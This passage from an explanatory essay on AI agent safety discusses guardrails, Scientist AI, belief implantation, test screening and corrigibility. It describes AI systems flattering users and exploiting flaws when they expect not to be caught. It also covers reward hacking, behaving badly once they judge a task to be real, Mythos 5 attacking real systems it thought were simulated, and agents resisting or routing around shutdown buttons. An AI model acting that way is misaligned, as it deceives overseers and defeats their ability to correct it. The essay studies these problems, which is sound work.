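| Live table with a misleading name | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Copy that a billing program reads | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |

The bound is the largest number in the last column. Here it is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. If the company could rule out the billing program, the bound would fall to about 0.04. That is still 400 times the company's threshold, so the gate would block the deletion.

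A stronger version of the bound drops implausible theories before taking the most pessimistic one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δπ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept, so the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is an upper bound. With α at 0.009, the company drops the live-table theory and keeps the other two, so the bound is 0.5. This is exactly right if the billing program reads the table.

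The example makes both versions look better than they are, because at most five theories can each have a prior of 0.2. If a million theories started out equally likely, the divisor would be 0.00000005, and a theory with a posterior of one in ten million could block an action if it predicted certain harm.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as independent observations from one fixed distribution accumulate. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm never underestimates the true risk. But the proof does not establish how many observations are enough, and Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption of independence unrealistic.

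### Caution and usefulness in the experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their agent had ten options, each with a set of yes-or-no features. A hidden rule, drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities, determined which features brought rewards. If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit "exploded" and the episode ended, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. Each guardrail blocked any choice whose estimated risk was above a threshold, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices under each one.

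| Guardrail's estimate of harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, but many at a threshold of 10% |
| The average over all theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| The stronger bound, with α close to 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost every choice and earned little |
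| The stronger bound, with α close to 1 | It blocked few choices, and explosions were frequent |

With α in the middle of its range, the stronger bound performed about as well as the simple average, and neither was consistently better. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for most values of α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee is useful only when α is below about 0.001. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of choices that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

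Even perfect knowledge did not prevent explosions at the 10% threshold, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A company therefore has to set its threshold based on both how many actions the agent will take and how bad each failure would be.

These experiments are so small that the guardrails could consider every theory. In real use, a guardrail would have to approximate the posteriors and search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposed an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both quickly, but the open problems they list include the errors of such networks and the lack of any limit on overcaution.

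### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a predictor of this kind called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, or that it would be true if someone took a certain action. Training aims to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the posteriors that Bayes' rule would give, based on a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

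Bengio and colleagues trace much of the danger from current models to two features of their training. Models learn to imitate human text, which may lead them to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages them to influence people. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both features.

To keep the predictor from imitating people, a preliminary step rewrites most text in the data as a record that somebody said something. If a note beside the database table reads "safe to delete", the predictor learns that an engineer wrote those words on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. During training, the predictor must also consider, as one possible explanation for the note, that the table really is safe to delete. When asked about the table, it should then estimate what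 is true, whereas an ordinary language model might give the answer a person would be likely to write.

Nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers after release, so that the predictor is never rewarded for influencing events. This rules out rewarding it for good outcomes, and even choosing between versions by how well they perform in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A separate program, which people can inspect, compares the predicted odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds too much.

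Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical version of this requirement. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a predictor the same as a version of it with those futures swapped. They prove that the exact posterior passes a similar test. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random and the predictor's forecasts can change the odds. A predictor that passes the test cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. The test does not rule out all steering, because the predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

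### What LawZero's theorem proves

Training involves chance, so it might produce a predictor that hides risks even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

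probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof is short. The dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the share across all the bands is too. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is useful only if *C* and *R* are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, and *R* to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental health chatbot, and serious harm requires the predictor to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000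 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly believed all the users were simulated might make all 10,000 errors because of that one belief. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

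Deleting the wrong table requires only one error, so the theorem offers the database company little protection. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. To guard against those mistakes, the company would have to rely on the paper's separate argument that the predictor becomes accurate as data and computing power increase. That argument assumes that the predictor correctly interprets the statements it receives and that training brings it close to the posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, and the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the true risk.

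### Why Bengio and colleagues expect honesty

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on the effects those answers will have, so an honest predictor can still be mistaken.

One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable, for instance by giving self-fulfilling forecasts. Proponents reply that each training run uses data collected in advance, so the predictor cannot improve its score by changing the future. If several forecasts would each come true once released, the program around the predictor chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

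The network might also develop a hidden goal and give misleading answers to pursue it. The predictor is supposed to justify difficult estimates with statements in ordinary language and assign each statement a probability, and training penalises inconsistencies between them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make deception hard to sustain, but they accept that the network may contain beliefs that never appear in words. If it does, their argument depends on such deceptive predictors being rare.

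A predictor can also become part of an agent with very little extra code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who maintains a widely used testing tool, makes this point about AI tools in general in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues agree that a system built around their predictor may be an agent, and their theorem does not cover such systems. They have not yet specified a complete method for rewriting the data, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work.

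### Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK programme

The Bayesian bound is one way to carry out Guaranteed Safe AI, a broader proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe the proposal as having three parts. A world model predicts what an action will cause, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the action meets the specification according to the world model. In the database example, the weighted list of theories is the world model, "no loss of data that anyone needs" is the specification, and the comparison of the bound with the threshold is the verifier.

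Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The planned test areas included energy networks and clinical trials.

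ARIA's programme has since stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the project was meant to create would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and also dropped the next round of physical applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that events disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

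Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack that software. This work is closer to the verified gates that Moon and Varshney propose than to a predictor that models the world. ARIA will probably not test the original idea on a power grid or a clinical trial soon, though the change in focus does not show that the idea was wrong.

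### When the true theory is missing

All of the bounds assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If it isn't, more evidence may not help. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories on the list are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. An agent whose world model leaves out the truth has the same problem, so adding a predictor may only move the problem from one system to another.

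A longer list of theories is less likely to omit the true one. Scientist AI's theories can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this covers every known scientific model. But a longer list also leaves a smaller prior for each theory. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, one that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. The bound would then have to account for many theories that nobody would normally consider, and it may block nearly everything, at least until the company has enough evidence to eliminate most of the alarming theories.

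It could also watch for signs that the list is wrong. Ammann wants systems to check whether new observations fit the mathematical model of their environment, and to report anomalies. This would help if the missing fact produces observable signs before the harmful action, but a billing program that reads the table once a year may produce none.

### Defining harm

The predictor also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that defining harm is a very difficult moral question, and that writing a definition that withstands a system trying to exploit it might amount to solving alignment. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because nobody trains the predictor to score well on it. This is a good answer for the predictor, but the agent it checks may still look for harmful actions that the definition leaves out.

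People can describe harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can treat each reasonable interpretation as another theory. For example, if "data that anyone needs" might include old test results, the predictor estimates a higher risk of harm from deleting them. This is safer than settling on one interpretation too early, but it leads to more refusals.

A subtler problem is that the predictor may learn from records of harm rather than from harm itself. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the theory that predicts harm from the theory that predicts recorded harm. An agent that altered the records could then cause harm that the second theory would not predict. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a sufficiently cautious predictor would keep considering both theories. If the definition of harm includes tampering with the records, the predictor could block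 the first attempt.

Scientist AI's guardrail also measures an action's harm relative to doing nothing, so it assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true for the database agent, but an agent that runs a hospital's backup power might cause a death by waiting, so it would need a different default.

### When the predictor makes the same mistake

A predictor that reads the same false label as the agent may believe it too, as one of Anthropic's monitors believed Mythos 5's claims about being in a simulation. Scientist AI is meant to be harder to fool this way because it would record only that the agent made such claims, then judge separately whether they were true. This could plausibly help, but not if all the company's records contain the same error.

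The agent may also find the predictor's weak points. Suppose a predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand. An agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. The exact Bayesian bound prevents this because it covers every action at once, but a neural network that only approximates the bound lacks this protection. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit such loopholes. A company can reduce the risk by limiting how many times an agent may revise a refused action before a person reviews it.

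### Predicting people and biology

Many serious harms depend on how people, bodies or societies react. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving guarantees. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, it would be very hard to get models and measurements accurate enough for strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the difficulty into the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. One proposal would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

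Steve Omohundro, who has argued alongside the physicist Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He said that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, that engineers have reliable models for many purposes, and that people can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter replied that proving what a program does is much easier than proving that it will never harm anything else, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, and no specification could list every such possibility. Omohundro then explained that the aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, a narrower goal than predicting all of an agent's effects.

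Dickson's argument is strongest against formal proof. A Bayesian predictor doesn't need complete rules, because it can express uncertainty as a probability. But where people know little, many theories of harm remain plausible, and a predictor that accounts for them all will block a lot of useful work. If it drops the less plausible ones to allow more research, it may miss a danger like the undiscovered pathogen in Großmann's drug example.

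## The view that the agent's beliefs must themselves be made safe

Xu and colleagues think safety has to start with an agent's beliefs, whereas gates and predictors leave those beliefs alone and try to stop the harmful actions that follow from them. In their account, an agent can learn from everything it observes, act rationally on what it has learned, and still settle into harmful behaviour because its world model cannot represent the truth. Better rewards may not correct such an agent, so Xu and colleagues want developers to control what it is able to believe.

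### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Xu and colleagues take their framework from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. An agent has a set of actions and a set of theories about what each action leads to. Let *Q*(*y* | *a*) be the true probability that action *a* leads to outcome *y*, and let *T*(*y* | *a*) be the probability according to theory *T*. The theory's error for that action is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

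Σ *Q*(*y* | *a*) ln [*Q*(*y* | *a*) / *T*(*y* | *a*)],

which is zero if the theory gets every probability right and positive otherwise. The agent's world model is misspecified if, for some action, even the best available theory has an error above zero.

The best-fitting belief is the theory with the smallest average error, where the error for each action is weighted by how often the agent takes that action. The agent's beliefs therefore depend partly on its own habits, and errors about actions it never takes have no weight. The best response is the action with the highest expected utility under the best-fitting belief.

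Their first example is a chatbot that wants approval from users who are wrong about something. It can agree with them or correct them. All its theories put agreement and honesty on a single scale, so if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, the chatbot assumes that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users really approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. No value of θ fits both figures. If the chatbot agrees in a share *s* of its answers, the best fit is

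θ = 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

A chatbot that always agrees settles on an estimate of 0.6, infers that correcting people would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. Nothing it observes contradicts this. A chatbot that always corrects people settles on 0.2 and keeps correcting them. With an accurate world model, either chatbot would choose correction because it wins more approval. With the flawed model, rewarding honesty a little more than flattery is not enough. Honesty is the only stable outcome if correction wins approval more than half the time and agreement less than half the time.

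### An agent that never asks

To find every kind of behaviour that could last, Xu and colleagues start with a list of all the agent's actions. They keep only those that are a best response to some belief the agent could learn from a mixture of the actions on the list. They repeat this step with the shorter list until no more actions can be removed. By their definition, the system is safe only if every remaining action is acceptable.

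Suppose the database agent can either delete a table or ask for approval first, with the same values as before. It has two theories. One is that somebody needs one in a million of the tables that look unused, which makes deleting worth about 0.999, more than the 0.9 for asking. The other is that somebody needs one in 50, which makes deleting worth −19.02. The second theory is true, but when a deletion does harm, the owner finds out months later and the agent never hears about it.

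| What the agent does | What it observes | Theories that fit | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | Storage becomes free | Both | Delete under the first, ask under the second |
| Always asks | The owner refuses 2% of requests | The second | Ask |
| Sometimes asks | The owner refuses 2% of those requests | The second | Ask |

An agent that always deletes never sees a refusal, so it never sees the evidence that it needed approval. Its optimistic theory still fits its observations perfectly, and deleting is still a best response to that theory. Neither action is eliminated, so the system fails the test.

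The world model in this example is not misspecified, since the true theory is on the agent's list. The agent just never collects the evidence that would pick it out. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that always behaves honestly and so never learns how likely it would be to get caught if it did not. (The database example stretches their model slightly, because their agents observe every outcome they care about.)

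The company could break the loop by forcing the agent to ask about some tables chosen at random. The agent could then no longer always delete, only the second theory would fit, and deleting would drop off the list. But this works slowly when harm is rare. Suppose somebody needed one table in 5,000. The agent should still ask every time, but it would typically need to ask about 5,000 questions before its first refusal. If it asked about one table in 20, it would have handled 100,000 tables by then and deleted about 19 that somebody needed.

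The criterion is limited because the theorem Xu and colleagues rely on covers only the agent's eventual behavior. Under the theorem, an agent that keeps learning by Bayes' rule and eventually acts optimally on its beliefs ends up using only the surviving actions. It may still do harm before then, and a single deletion may be enough to ruin a company. Applying the criterion would also require a complete list of the beliefs an agent could learn, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

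### Experiments on six models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, in more than 30,000 trials. In the first experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or to correct the user. Each choice had a fixed probability of earning a score of 1 rather than 0. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each, and showed the model its last ten results.

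The models reliably corrected the user only when corrections usually scored and agreement usually did not. When both usually scored, some runs got stuck on agreement. When neither did, the models kept switching between the two. The theory predicts all of this, but a much simpler rule of repeating whatever just scored and switching after a zero predicts roughly the same results. The experiment doesn't show which the models were following.

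In the second experiment, the model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting it earned 100 points if nobody noticed and lost 100 if somebody did, so it was better than reporting only if the chance of detection was below 45%. The researchers varied the true chance from 0 to 100% and used the prompt to give the model one of three outlooks. Models given an overconfident outlook exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was certain, while those given a pessimistic one almost never did, even when detection was impossible. When the prompt kept their estimate of the risk between 10% and 60%, models exploited the flaw at a rate in between, and often still did so when the true risk was above 45%.

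This is a weak test of the theory, because the prompts more or less dictated the results. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which is a value, not a belief. A model that merely followed instructions would have behaved the same way. The results show that a belief stated in a prompt can outweigh ten rounds of contrary evidence, but not that developers can build a model that is unable to believe otherwise.

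Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to build one. Developers could train a model on many more examples of failure and caution, remove the internal circuits that represent low risk, or add a separate risk assessor that cannot report a risk below some minimum. The last is the most concrete, but if the assessor could never put the chance that a table is live below one in 10,000, the database agent would ask about every table. This would have the same effect as a gate that sends every deletion to a person.

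The right minimum also depends on what the agent values. In the security game, a prize of 1,000 points instead of 100 would raise the break-even risk from 45% to 90%. An agent that could not believe the risk was below 80% would be safe with the smaller prize but not with the larger one. Making beliefs safe therefore requires knowing the agent's values, or at least limiting how much it can believe it would gain.

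### Training on synthetic documents

Developers can also try to change what a model believes by training it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news stories, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where some claim is true, and developers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each claim.

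The researchers measured "belief depth" in three ways. To test generality, they set tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. To test robustness, they warned the model that its recent training contained something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represented the claim the same way as things it already took to be true.

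The results depended mainly on how plausible the claim was. Models generally held on to false claims about recent events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. They also held on to subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One model cited the usual advice of 350°F for cakes but still chose 450°F.

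Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When challenged, models often abandoned beliefs that the researchers had supplied only in a prompt, which is another reason to draw only limited conclusions from the security game.

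*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether a model actually holds an implanted belief is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes, since the model may only be role-playing.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) showed that a belief can pass the depth tests and still not have its intended effect. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat on tests without concluding that it was bad in general.

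The model defended the belief when challenged, but after further training on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, it became more misaligned than models without the belief. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Putting the same message in the prompt during that training prevented the problem.

In another test, the researchers implanted a new association between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, and this one did affect what the model learned later. They conclude that the method can add new associations but struggles to override old ones, though they tested only one model and one training environment. If they are right, the method would struggle to correct a model's existing habit of concluding that it is in a simulation.

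### Keeping an agent unsure whether a task is real

Developers could instead leave an agent uncertain about whether it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a company that does not know whether its agent is aligned. The company runs *N* tests that look exactly like the real task, wipes the agent's memory after each one, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. The agent knows about this arrangement but cannot tell which stage it has reached.

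A misaligned agent gains *R* if it behaves badly in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the company never uses it. Because every stage looks the same, it must behave well with the same probability *p* each time. Its expected payoff is

*p*^*N* × [*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*],

where *p*^*N* is its chance of passing all the tests. This is highest when

*p* = [*N* / (*N* + 1)] × [*R* / (*R* + 1)].

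If *R* is 9, the agent never behaves well more than 90% of the time, because above that level it would lose more from the real task than it gained. With 10 tests, it behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 100 tests, it behaves well 89% of the time, but its chance of passing them all is about one in 100,000. The company would therefore screen out almost every such agent with 100 tests, but it would have poor control over any that passed, which would still behave badly in 11% of real tasks.

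Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works in the long run if the agent sees clues about whether it is in a test, as long as every clue appears in tests with some minimum probability. A clue that appears only in real work breaks the screening. Testers must also be able to recognise bad behaviour. The model leaves out honest mistakes, since its aligned agent always knows which action is good.

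The scheme makes the misaligned agent in the model behave better because the task might be real, but it can make an agent behave worse if that agent thinks harm in a test doesn't count. If the company runs *N* tests for every real task, and the agent cannot tell them apart, it should assign probability *N* / (*N* + 1) to being in a test. Suppose it sees a live table and thinks deleting it would be worth 1 in a test. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent that counts a real loss as 1 will delete the table once it is more than 95% sure that it is in a test, which takes only 20 tests per real task. An agent that counts the loss as 1,000 will delete it once there are about 10,000 tests per real task.

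Mythos 5 seems to have made a version of this mistake when it attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. Developers could avoid the problem by training agents to always treat apparent harm as real. This would make an agent's conduct depend less on whether it believes its environment is simulated, rather than making that belief itself safe.

### Objections to implanting beliefs

An agent needs mostly true beliefs to do its work. Xu and colleagues themselves cite proofs that an agent that can handle widely varying conditions must have learned an accurate model of what causes what, though they add that real models learn only useful simplifications. A database agent that believed every table was probably live would ask about copies it had made a minute earlier. The objection is much weaker if the implanted belief is true. Developers could train the agent on accurate accounts of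 live tables with misleading names, and the results on plausibility suggest that these warnings would be easier to implant than a convenient falsehood.

New evidence can also undo an implanted belief. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that a single, carefully refined piece of fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's belief score for false claims to 85.4%. Fabricated evidence also changed models' advice on questions such as whether to get vaccinated. An attacker could use the same technique against a belief developers had implanted for safety.

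Later training may be a greater threat. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour profit over the charter, it did so only 13% of the time. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The researchers had implanted a motivation rather than a belief about facts, but developers who checked only what the model said would have missed the change.

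False beliefs may also spread. Slocum and colleagues found that models sometimes brought up implanted claims where they were not relevant. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made this less common.

A false belief that a model only partly adopts may cause more misalignment than one it fully adopts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems and then asked it unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on slightly wrong answers, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurd ones. In a second experiment, they taught models false versions of 12 news events. Misalignment was worse in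 models that still represented the true version internally while stating the false one. For 11 of the 12 events, misalignment was milder when the training data described a coherent world in which the false version was true.

Synthetic documents also describe a coherent world, so they may carry less of this risk, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test them. The risk would be most worrying for claims the model finds implausible, since it may learn to repeat them without believing them.

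Finally, a model that learns its developers deceive it has reason to doubt them when they tell the truth. In Anthropic's re-runs, telling Mythos 5 flatly that a host was on the public internet worked because the model accepted the statement. A model that expected developers to lie about what is real might have dismissed it as part of the test. Chen and colleagues raise a separate moral concern that repeatedly running an AI system with an altered memory may be wrong if such systems have welfare.

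Of these methods, only the risk assessor with a fixed minimum could support a strict guarantee, and that guarantee would come from a component outside the model that works much like a gate. Training can make harmful beliefs less common, as Anthropic's added exercises did for biased reasoning, but later training or a persuasive document may bring them back. No one has shown that training makes these beliefs as rare as the database company needs. These experiments measured changes of several percentage points or more, so they were far too coarse to show it.

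## The view that an agent can be made to defer to people despite its beliefs

If training cannot make harmful beliefs rare enough, developers might instead build an agent that lets people overrule it. The database agent could be sure that a table is a copy and still wait for the owner's answer, or stop halfway through a job when told to. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. This is attractive because nobody has to foresee the error. A rule against deleting live tables covers one kind of mistake, but a person who can stop the agent can respond to any mistake noticed in time.

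Some mistakes happen too fast for a person to stop the agent. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an agent that stops on command would probably have done the same damage, but one that asked for permission first would not have. Researchers have worked on both kinds of deference, which need different guarantees.

### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it creates should be corrigible too. They expected most goals to conflict with these requirements, because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on and keeping that goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this doesn't follow for an agent with several goals, since one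 of them may be respect for what people want. The objection is fair, but such an agent could still resist if it wrongly believed that people wanted it to keep running.

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal and receives a separate reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. The agent gains by preventing the press if the reward is too small, and by causing it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large.

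Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount either way. Let *N* be the agent's score on its normal goal and *S* its score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action *a*, the agent receives *S* + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

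The expected reward is then the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up any reward to change the chance of one. Once the press comes, *f*(*a*) is fixed, and the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly.

Soares and colleagues proved that until the button is pressed, this agent behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press it. If the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, it will not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery stop on command. It may also press its own button for a bad reason. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin shows heads in every case without a press. The agent therefore expects 10 and builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

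In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer that gives agents a reason to protect the layer's own key parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts indifference with an approach in which the agent is unsure exactly what people want and so has a reason to listen to them.

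### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this second approach. An agent wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The two main options are worth

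acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is better because a rational person who knows the action's value will block it exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than acting, and is better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the agent is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and asking are both worth 10 before the cost of asking, so any cost makes it act. With a cost of 0.1, it asks only if it puts the chance of harm above 0.002, because the expected benefit of asking is 50 times that chance. An agent that puts the chance at 0.001 will act, even if the evidence supports a chance of 0.1. The agent defers only because it is in doubt, so it won't defer when it is confidently wrong.

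People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e* to the agent in the example, so it still waits unless the person is wrong more than about 36% of the time. An agent that is 99% sure the action is good waits only if *e* is below about 5%, and one that is certain doesn't wait if *e* is above zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

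Sometimes an agent should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confidently wrong will also believe that it knows better than the person with the switch.

Developers could make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Developers would therefore still need a well-calibrated agent, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

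### Errors that the agent cannot doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that an agent can ignore people even when it is uncertain about what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, the agent has a list of things people might want and learns from their actions which is right.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the agent's formula, so that the agent counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average result is

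0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. More evidence about what the person wants doesn't help either, because the wrong sign makes the risky action look good for every preference the agent thinks the person might have.

Carey then considered an agent with a fixed instruction to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action and shuts the agent down if it starts on the risky one. The payoff is 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach the same goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, a faulty agent will take it, and the average payoff is negative again. Giving the agent the reward it loses by shutting down works only if avoiding the button would reduce its reward. If the agent can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for instance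 by using the button's hardware for something else, it will do so.

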